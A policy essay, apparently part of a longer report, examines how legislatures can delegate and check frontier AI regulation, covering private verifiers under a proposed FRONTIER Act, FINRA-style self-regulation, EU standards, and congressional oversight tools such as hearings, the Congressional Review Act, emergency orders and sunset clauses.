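Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. A verifier that values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, calculates an expected harm of $1.3 billion and fails the model. Another that uses $5 million calculates $0.5 billion and passes it. Verifiers applying for a licence need not state in their plans how they value lives or benefits, so the Under Secretary could license both without noticing the difference. The developer would probably notice and could hire the second verifier.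 The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting common values in the minimum requirements for assessments, but would then be making the policy judgement.

### The case for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the general scheme in 2019 and called it "regulatory markets". A government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve those outcomes, and requires each company to buy services from one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licences of those that miss the targets.

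Elected members make the policy judgement when they set the accident rate, and specialists make the technical judgements about how to meet it. This is a good division of labour in principle, but it works only if the government can measure the outcome. Officials cannot count catastrophes from frontier AI the way they count car crashes, and Congress has not given verifiers a numerical target.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Ball argued that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that thresholds based on individual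 models had already failed to cover the first reasoning models. He wanted several approaches to oversight to compete because nobody knows which will work.

The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of competing private bodies, but it requires the biggest companies to hire one and protects the verifiers, rather than the developers, from lawsuits. Ball's version would also move a policy judgement out of public hands. A jury can now decide after an accident whether a developer was careful enough, but under his plan a private certifier would settle much of that question beforehand. The Trump administration seems unlikely to accept the bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should not get "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

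Another argument for private verifiers has become stronger since *Trump v. Slaughter*. The President can dismiss the head of an agency, but not the staff of a private company. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. Under the FRONTIER Act this independence would be only partial, because the Under Secretary, who answers to the President's cabinet, could refuse or revoke a licence.

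Private bodies may also be unable to run some tests. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill, introduced in November with a Republican colleague, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and generally follow its recommendations. This would shorten the chain of delegation, but more of the evidence would be classified.

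### Choosing and paying the verifier

A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act bars yearly auditors and the developers they audit from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result. It has no such rules for verifiers, whose judgements matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. The Act also doesn't specify who pays verifiers, though presumably the developer would. Only a handful of companies are big enough to need a verifier, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

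An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists studied private auditors who measured factories' pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring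 what an AI model can do, so a lenient AI verifier would be harder to catch.

The FRONTIER Act already allows one of those changes, because the Under Secretary can order a licensed verifier to repeat an assessment at any time. Assigning verifiers to developers would probably need a change to the bill, because it requires each developer to "retain" one. State legislators face the same question. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors.

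A lenient verifier mainly risks losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier's plan was materially misleading, or if the verifier seriously departs from the plan, loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or breaks its other duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models the verifier has verified fall short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is well designed because it gives verifiers a reason to put their criticisms in writing.

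But somebody has to discover that a model fell short. Suppose a careful verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the careless verifier would still have an 86% chance of a clean record, against 95% for the careful one. An Under Secretary who waited for disasters could not reliably tell them apart. To find the difference sooner, the government would need testers who could check the verifiers' work.

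Victims could do little to expose a bad verifier either. They could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the harm. The verifier would owe nothing for lost property, or for any harm that resulted from carelessly missing an obvious danger. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them, but a cap on damages would have given them more reason to be careful than immunity does.

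The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers have licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry, and what would make them more independent. The bill does not require it to assess whether the verifiers' conclusions were right. The first report would be due a year after enactment, too early to cover any compulsory assessments, because developers have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. The bill lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General demand the unredacted assessments, but gives members of Congress no such right. They would see only what the public sees unless they obtained more by subpoena.

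### Self-regulation in the securities industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single standards body instead of competing verifiers. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

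Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and decide what counts as a pass, and it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. All three tasks involve policy judgements. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory, though enforcing them would almost certainly require a statute.

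*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and several other companies supported a FINRA-style body for AI, and cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering one under the SEC. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September the White House settled instead for its voluntary accord, which has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

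The securities industry has used this arrangement for about ninety years. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, stock exchanges continued to discipline their own members, and the new SEC supervised the exchanges. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", holding its power in reserve while the industry policed itself.

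The SEC let the industry keep its most profitable rule, minimum commissions, until May 1975. Members of the New York exchange had agreed on such minimums since 1792. A month after the SEC abolished them, Congress required the exchanges and the NASD to get the SEC's approval for almost every rule change, and let the SEC amend their rules itself.

The NASD still failed to control its members. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD owned, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for not policing its dealers properly, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on improving enforcement. Christie and Schultz needed only trading data that any researcher could get, but no comparable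 public data exists for frontier AI, where developers hold most of the evidence.

Company auditors lost more of their power to regulate themselves than brokers did. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ended the accounting profession's self-regulation of public-company audits and gave oversight to a new board under the SEC.

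FINRA took over from the NASD in 2007, and complaints about leniency have continued. According to Kahn, former FINRA enforcement chief Brad Bennett said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding such firms. Courts have also demanded closer supervision of FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

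This history gives some support to both sides. Congress and the SEC did take back authority, without having to abolish self-regulation among brokers. However, they usually acted after a scandal or a crisis, and the SEC did not get full power over the exchanges' rules for 41 years. It could use that power because it had its own securities specialists, but it has no similar knowledge of AI. Kahn explains that the SEC is a candidate mainly because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. If the SEC could not evaluate a model, it would have formal authority over the new body but very little real authority. Even the authority Congress took back went to the SEC, and the President can now probably dismiss the SEC's members.

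Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body modelled on FINRA could work if AI companies' money pays for shared testing tools but not for deciding what "safe" means. They compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. FINRA's public board members outnumber its industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. In their plan, public-interest institutions would run the tests, and companies would commit money and access to their models for several years at a time so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

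Separating the funding would help with conflicts of interest, but it would not make the people who define "safe" answerable to voters. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on the body for allied governments and public interest organisations. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk itself and leave the body to work out how to test for it.

### Standards and the code of practice in Europe

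The EU relies on private bodies to write technical rules and to check compliance with some of them. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts on their committees draft the text, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow it.

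The standards are voluntary but have considerable legal effect. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers, unless there is evidence that the company does not (the "presumption of conformity"). Proving compliance in any other way costs more and is riskier, so most companies will probably use the standards. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. People often had to pay to read harmonised standards until 2024, when the Court ruled that the public interest required disclosure of several on toy safety.

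Some of the detail involves policy judgement. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A committee that writes a risk management standard can therefore influence how much discrimination from a hiring system counts as acceptable. Members of the European Parliament do not vote on the standard. Parliament or a national government can object that it does not meet the law's requirements, but the Commission decides whether the objection is right.

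Private committees can also affect when a law starts to apply. The Commission had asked for the AI standards by April 2025. They were not ready, which is partly why it proposed that November to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. This should weaken the committees' control over the timetable, but only if the Commission has enough experts to write them.

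For general-purpose models, the EU uses a code of practice published in July 2025. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives then judged the code adequate. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though it does not give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in their own way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

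That chapter requires each developer to set and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission can challenge the criteria and fine developers that break the AI Act. A European developer's criteria therefore go first to a public authority that can reject them, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would go first to a firm the developer had hired. The Commission still needs enough expertise of its own to find flaws in a developer's reasoning.

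Elected politicians last made binding decisions on these matters when Parliament and national ministers passed the Act. In March 2025 several members of Parliament who had negotiated it complained that a draft of the code made it optional to assess some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They could write to the Commission but had no vote on the code. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights.

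## The tools legislatures use to check a regulator

A legislature settles most of its later powers over a regulator when it writes the law. The AI Act gave members of the European Parliament no vote on the draft code of practice, so they could only write letters about it. Procedures, appointments and statutory criteria shape a decision before the regulator makes it. Reports, hearings and budgets let legislators follow the work and put pressure on officials. Afterwards, legislators may be able to veto the decision, repeal it or let the regulator's power expire. They know most about a decision once it has been made, but by then it is hardest to change. In the United States, they nearly always need the President's signature to cancel it.

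### Steering the regulator in advance

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators can steer an agency without understanding its subject, by choosing the procedures it must follow. If officials have to publish a draft and take comments, they cannot surprise legislators with a finished policy that is hard to reverse, and people who would lose from the draft have time to complain to their representatives. Officials built the federal testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 without publishing a draft, so neither the people affected nor members of Congress could object to it before it was finished.

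Legislators can also favour one side through the burden of proof, a form of what McCubbins and his colleagues called stacking the deck. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, the EPA had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the chemicals law. A developer needs no permission to release a model, and if the Secretary of Commerce orders it withdrawn, the Secretary must show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Hassabis's standards body would eventually work more like the drug regulator, since models would have to pass its tests before release. When testers can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 0.5% and 15%, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. Legislators who vote on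 where to place that burden therefore make one of the main policy judgements about frontier AI, even if they know nothing about the tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether legislatures can stack the deck by designing a regulator's procedures to favour certain groups. Steven Balla (1998) studied a Medicare reform that Congress meant to favour family doctors over specialists, and found little sign that the comment procedure helped the family doctors. An AI regulator would probably hear mostly from developers and verifiers, because the people a catastrophe would harm do not know in advance that they would be among its victims.

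Legislatures can check a regulator more directly by writing criteria into statute. In *The Future is Loper Bright*, Dudley (2025), a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told a Senate subcommittee that agencies may now have more reason to present policy choices as science. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law but still tend to accept its findings of fact. She wants statutes to make agencies state their assumptions and give a range of estimates based on different reasonable ones. The FRONTIER Act openly weighs benefits against risks rather than treating the limit as a purely scientific question. If it also made verifiers state the value they put on a life, the Under Secretary could see at once when two of them used different values.

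Dudley would also have agencies decide, when they write a rule, how they will later judge whether it worked. For incident reporting, a regulator could commit to counting how many serious incidents came to light through developers' reports and how many through journalists or outside researchers. If most came from outsiders, Congress would know the rule was failing, and the regulator could not easily switch to a more favourable measure afterwards.

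### Patrols and alarms

Legislators still have to find out what the regulator does with its power. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), described two ways of doing so. On a "police patrol", a committee examines a sample of an agency's work for trouble. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and organised groups ways to inspect and challenge the agency's decisions, then waits for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that patrols were rare because members sensibly prefer alarms, and not because Congress neglected oversight, as scholars had thought. Members on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that bother nobody. If they wait for an alarm, other people do most of the searching, and a member who responds to one earns a voter's gratitude.

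Suppose a regulator makes 200 decisions a year and gets four of them badly wrong. If committee staff examine ten decisions at random, they have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four. If outsiders notice and report half of all bad decisions, the committee has a 94% chance of hearing about at least one without its staff examining any. But if outsiders notice and report only one bad decision in fifty, that chance falls to 8%. Random checks work better than outside reports when the share of decisions that staff examine is larger than the share of bad decisions that outsiders report, provided that staff recognise a bad decision when they see one.

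Outsiders probably notice few of a regulator's mistakes in frontier AI. A farmer knows when an official has cut his quota, but nobody outside the laboratory and the testing team can tell that a test for help with biological weapons was too easy to pass, and there may be no victims for years. The few people who can see the evidence also tend to complain only when the regulator is too strict. Anthropic objected within hours when it thought the government had been too strict, but a developer that benefits from a lenient decision has no reason to mention it.

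The FRONTIER Act would provide some early warning by requiring AI developers to report four kinds of incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four require no actual harm. For example, a developer would have to report that a model had escaped its control even if nobody was hurt. The commentary adds that the government could still act only on large events, because an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

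Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general could learn about an incident many months before Congress does. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports. They could also sue over violations. Congress would get one summary a year, starting in January 2028, with the incidents anonymised and combined. Members of the public could also file reports, but the Under Secretary would not have to review them.

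Company employees are the people most likely to spot a problem that their managers would prefer to keep quiet. The sponsors' June draft protected employees who report problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no such protections, although Broadband Breakfast mentions a separate AI whistleblower bill from Obernolte. Employees could use the confidential channel for the public, but they would have to trust that their employer would never find out. Restoring the June protections would be one of the easiest ways to improve the bill's system for bringing problems to light.

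Patrols are also more practical here than in most industries because there are so few companies to oversee. New Deal officials, by contrast, set quotas for millions of farmers. If five AI companies counted as "very large", their verifiers would produce at least ten assessments a year, and a few committee staff could read them all. Congress would first have to give those staff access to the unredacted versions.

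Legislatures also need someone to respond when a problem is reported. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a planned rapid-response body for AI failures. It will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out what happened. A caucus is an informal group that, unlike a committee, cannot subpoena records, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to tell it.

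#### Hearings and money

Hearings seem to change what agencies do. *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State* (Menashi and Epstein, 2024) cites a study by the legal scholar Brian Feinstein of more than 14,000 agency actions. When Congress held a hearing on an alleged infraction, the agency was 18.5% less likely to repeat it. If 40 in 100 infractions would otherwise recur, about 33 would recur after hearings. That reduction is worth having, but hearings may not account for all of it, because committees may choose problems that an agency was already likely to fix. Committees also cannot hold hearings on problems that nobody has noticed.

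Menashi, a federal judge, and Daniel Epstein, a law professor, give the example of gas stoves. After a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested that the commission might consider banning them, Republican members of Congress attacked the idea on social media in posts that drew tens of millions of views. Within hours the commission denied planning a ban. The alarm was fast and effective, but it worked because millions of people own a gas stove and know what losing it would mean. Raising the coverage threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would probably not cause the same outcry. Officials also learned from the episode that a ban was unpopular, which may have little to do with whether the stoves are dangerous.

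Congress has more power through the budget. A President can veto a spending bill but cannot make Congress pass one, so members can cut an office's funding without his consent. Cuts are a poor tool for members who want stricter regulation, since an AI office with less money would check less. A better tool for them is a condition in the Commerce Department's budget that bars it from spending money on raising the threshold. The President would have to veto the whole bill to remove the condition. In practice, Congress rarely handles budgets this carefully. Menashi and Epstein report that it had passed all its spending bills on time only four times in five decades, and that it often packs hundreds of unrelated measures into one bill at the end of the year.

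### Cancelling a decision

From 1932 until 1983, Congress often gave itself a quicker remedy, the legislative veto. This was a clause that let both chambers, one chamber or even a single committee cancel a decision made under a delegated power without the President's approval.

A clause in the US immigration statute let either chamber of Congress overrule a decision to suspend someone's deportation. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, because it would cause extreme hardship. In December 1975 the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five others from a list of 340 people. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House had in effect made law, because it had changed a person's legal rights. Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only by passing a measure through both chambers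 and presenting it to the President.

Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling doomed nearly 200 statutory provisions. He thought it forced Congress either to refuse to delegate or to give up control over how officials used delegated power. A Democratic House would find a legislative veto useful in 2027 if President Trump's appointee tried to raise the threshold for frontier models. But the House's handling of Chadha counts against the tool. The House passed its veto without a printed text, a debate or a recorded vote. Members relied on a subcommittee chairman, so the House approved one member's decision without scrutiny when it was supposed to be checking an official's.

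Congress kept writing legislative vetoes into law after *Chadha*, although they no longer had legal force. Louis Fisher, a specialist at the Library of Congress, had counted more than 400 new ones by 2005, many of which required a committee's approval before an agency moved money between programmes. Agencies often comply because the same committees will write their next budget. An AI office that needed money every year might accept a similar arrangement, at least while the President allowed it.

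#### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 replaced part of the power over agencies that Congress had lost. Agencies must send each new rule to both chambers before it takes effect, and members then have about 60 working days to pass a joint resolution cancelling it. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee, and a simple majority of the Senate can pass it without the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void and the agency cannot issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute allows it.

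A resolution to cancel a rule under the US Congressional Review Act needs the President's signature, and Presidents rarely sign one against a rule their own appointees have just written. Congress therefore uses the Act mainly after the presidency passes to the other party. It cancelled one rule in 2001, 16 across 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and about 20 in 2025. Agencies issue roughly 3,000 rules each year. By the start of 2026, Presidents had vetoed more than a dozen other resolutions, and Congress had overridden none of the vetoes.

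Rules that an agency submits near the end of a session get a new review period in the next one, so a new President and Congress can cancel rules the old administration issued in its last months. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would protect its most important rules from this. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the Under Secretary would have to issue those rules later that year, well before a new President took office in January 2029.

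Cancelling a rule also helps only when members would rather go without it. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold, a successful resolution would restore the old number, as its supporters would want. But if the minimum requirements for safety frameworks were too weak, a resolution would leave no minimum. The ban on similar rules might then give developers grounds to challenge a stronger replacement. The Act also does not cover orders to a single company, such as Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

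#### The European veto

The European Parliament can veto the Commission's delegated acts under the AI Act, a kind of power that *Chadha* denies to the US Congress. If Parliament objects within three months, or six with an extension, the delegated act never takes effect, and the Commission cannot overrule the objection. Parliament cannot amend a delegated act. An objection needs the votes of 361 of the 720 members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting.

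Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation, but measures already in force would stay. The latest threshold would therefore remain, and the Commission could no longer change it. This makes revocation a strong threat if the Commission needs to make changes every year, but not if it has already made the ones it wanted.

The Commission's current five-year delegation ends in August 2029 and renews itself unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end, which gives members about six months to study the report before the deadline to object. That deadline falls around 1 May 2029, when most members will be leaving or campaigning for the European elections expected that June. Parliament's veto is easier to use than Congress's, but Parliament could easily miss the deadline.

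### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines several of these tools in its emergency rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The table shows the latest date for each step if the developer asks for a hearing.

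| Days after the provisional order | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 3 | Four congressional committees receive the order and the reasons for it |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the outcome of the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends, unless the Secretary renews it |

Under the bill, a final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model off the market for nearly a year would take four findings, one for the final order and one for each of three renewals. The committees would receive a copy of each finding, and a report twice a year on every order, hearing and lawsuit.

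This would clearly improve on the events of June 2026, when the government's letter to Anthropic was still secret three days after Lutnick signed it. The bill would also make these orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary could still try to avoid the section by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

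The restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and a provisional order that short would escape most of the bill's checks. Courts could not review it before a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the four committees might be the only outsiders with a right to see the reasons for the order, and they would have no vote. Congress could partly fix this by requiring the Secretary to publish provisional orders within a week, with redactions.

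The bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, using any methods the department has published for judging such risks. If the department has published none, the bill requires no assessment. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have good reason not to publish any, so Congress should set a deadline for publishing the methods.

Experience with national emergencies suggests that renewals can become routine. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President can extend an emergency each year by publishing a notice. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but neither held such a vote until 2019. That year both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had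 declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Congress originally meant to be able to end emergencies without the President's signature, but *Chadha* made that impossible.

The FRONTIER Act's renewals are harder to obtain, because each needs current facts and a judge can review it. Congress could go further and make any order end after its first renewal, about seven months in, unless both chambers passed a joint resolution to continue it. This would be compatible with *Chadha*, since Congress would be acting by law. But a dangerous model could then return because the Senate was deadlocked, and the developer would need to win over only one chamber to block the resolution. A guaranteed vote on whether to end the order would be safer. The President could veto the result, but members would at least have to say publicly what they thought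 of the evidence.

### Powers that expire

A sunset clause makes a whole statute or power expire on a set date unless legislators pass a new law to keep it. A President who benefited from it could therefore no longer protect it simply by vetoing its repeal.

The USA PATRIOT Act shows how renewals become routine and how an expiry date can still help. Congress passed section 215, on access to business records, in 2001 with an expiry date at the end of 2005. It renewed the section several times up to 2011, while many members did not know that the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this by leaking a court order. When the section next expired, in June 2015, members who wanted change could refuse to renew it as it stood, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry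 date gave them leverage only once they knew how the section was being used. The federal test for covered frontier models is also classified, so an expiry date without more disclosure would probably lead to the same uninformed renewals.

Some expiry dates have little effect. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress had provided more than $500 billion for 2024 to activities whose authorisations had expired. In *The Future is Loper Bright*, Schwartz (2025), a former member of the House, gave the Senate a Bipartisan Policy Center report on the problem. According to the report, programmes and agencies go years without formal review, which leaves outdated laws in force. Members keep funding the programmes because they want them to continue and have no time to rewrite the laws behind them.

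US states have tried setting expiry dates for whole agencies. Colorado was the first, in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within five years, though several later dropped them. Texas still sets expiry dates for most of its agencies, usually 12 years apart, and has abolished or merged about 90 agencies since 1977. Staff of a permanent commission study each agency before its date arrives, so legislators have that research when they decide whether to renew it.

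The effect of an expiry date in an AI law depends largely on which provisions expire. If developers' duties end after five years, developers gain from delay and can demand concessions in return for a renewal. If the limits on state laws end instead, developers have to persuade Congress to renew them or face new state rules, and Congress could ask for something in exchange, such as a lower threshold. Congress would have more leverage if only the limits on state laws expired than under the June draft, which would have ended both together, or the July bill, which would end neither.

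### Will members use them?

Members of Congress may want less control than all of this assumes. Menashi and Epstein argue that Congress has organised itself to watch agencies while the agencies make policy. In 1946 it matched its committees to the agencies and told the committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness". This arrangement suits members personally, because delegating broadly lets them take credit for clean air and blame the agency for the costs. Hearings are also easier to arrange than statutes, since a hearing needs only one committee and a statute needs both chambers and the President. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park found that members who grandstand at hearings win more votes, but that being an effective legislator makes no difference to vote share. On this view, members given a stronger tool would still prefer a hearing. Menashi and Epstein conclude that Congress should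 embrace oversight and stop apologising for it.

They are probably right about the next two years, when Democrats can investigate freely but can pass only what Trump will sign. As a general policy for frontier AI, their advice is riskier. The report that Schwartz submitted describes oversight as inherently reactive and warns that it takes time from legislating. In this field, the event that prompts a hearing could be a catastrophe. Hearings also get some of their force from what Congress might do next. If officials learn that members never cut a budget or change a law, they will worry less about a hostile hearing.

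A tool can have an effect without being used. An agency that knows Congress can easily reject its rule may propose a milder one, just as Oregon's school boards had less room to demand money once voters had a safety net. The Congressional Review Act gives little protection while the President supports the agency. Automatic expiry gives more protection because it works even if members are busy or afraid of blame. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act ends within 45 days even if no one in Congress has read it.

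Members' incentives can also change. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November. Park's result comes from a period when few voters followed any particular bill. If voters now care which AI laws their representatives pass, legislating may win members more votes than it used to. However, the poll grouped AI with data centres, so it may mostly reflect worries about electricity bills.

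Democrats have promised investigations of Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and much else, so frontier testing will compete with these for committees' time. A committee that took it up could question the Director of the National Security Agency, in closed session if necessary, about how the score for covered frontier models was set and which models fell just short of it. Trahan is still rewriting the FRONTIER Act and could use the answers in her bill.

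## Giving legislatures expertise of their own

If a congressional committee questions the Director of the National Security Agency about the classified cyber test for frontier models, its members will need someone who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. At present that person would probably come from the executive branch, a developer or an outside group with its own views. Congress could instead employ its own specialists or concentrate expertise in one committee, and AI tools may help its staff check an agency's work.

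### How much a second opinion helps

Congress's experts could deter a regulator from misleading members without knowing as much as the regulator's own experts. Suppose an agency is tempted to leave an awkward finding out of a report. It gains G if nobody notices and loses L, perhaps in money or reputation, if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is q, the agency can expect to benefit from the omission only when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, so it does better to be honest once q rises above G / (G + L). If L is four times G, an office that spots slightly more than one omission in five is enough to deter the agency. But if members never punish an agency that misleads them, L is close to zero and the office will deter hardly any omissions.

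Honest mistakes are harder to deal with, because the office has to find them. Suppose testers overlook a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have one, and a congressional office would overlook it in 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only 8% of those models. But suppose half of the testers' mistakes come from incomplete data that a developer gave them. An office that has to use the same data will repeat all of those mistakes and catch 60% of the others, so both will miss the ability in 14% of the models. Congress therefore needs to give its experts their own access to the evidence, in addition to paying their salaries.

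The choice of experts also matters. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's model of slanted advice to two advisers who speak in turn. They proved that a decision-maker gains nothing by consulting both if they lean in the same direction, but always gains if they lean in opposite directions. A committee that has already heard from one AI company may therefore learn little from a second that wants the same lenient rules, however skilled its engineers are.

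### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its own technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* explains how it worked. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, appointed OTA's director for six years. The chairman of any congressional committee could request a study. OTA's staff checked whether they had the resources and could provide useful information, and whether members of both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead.

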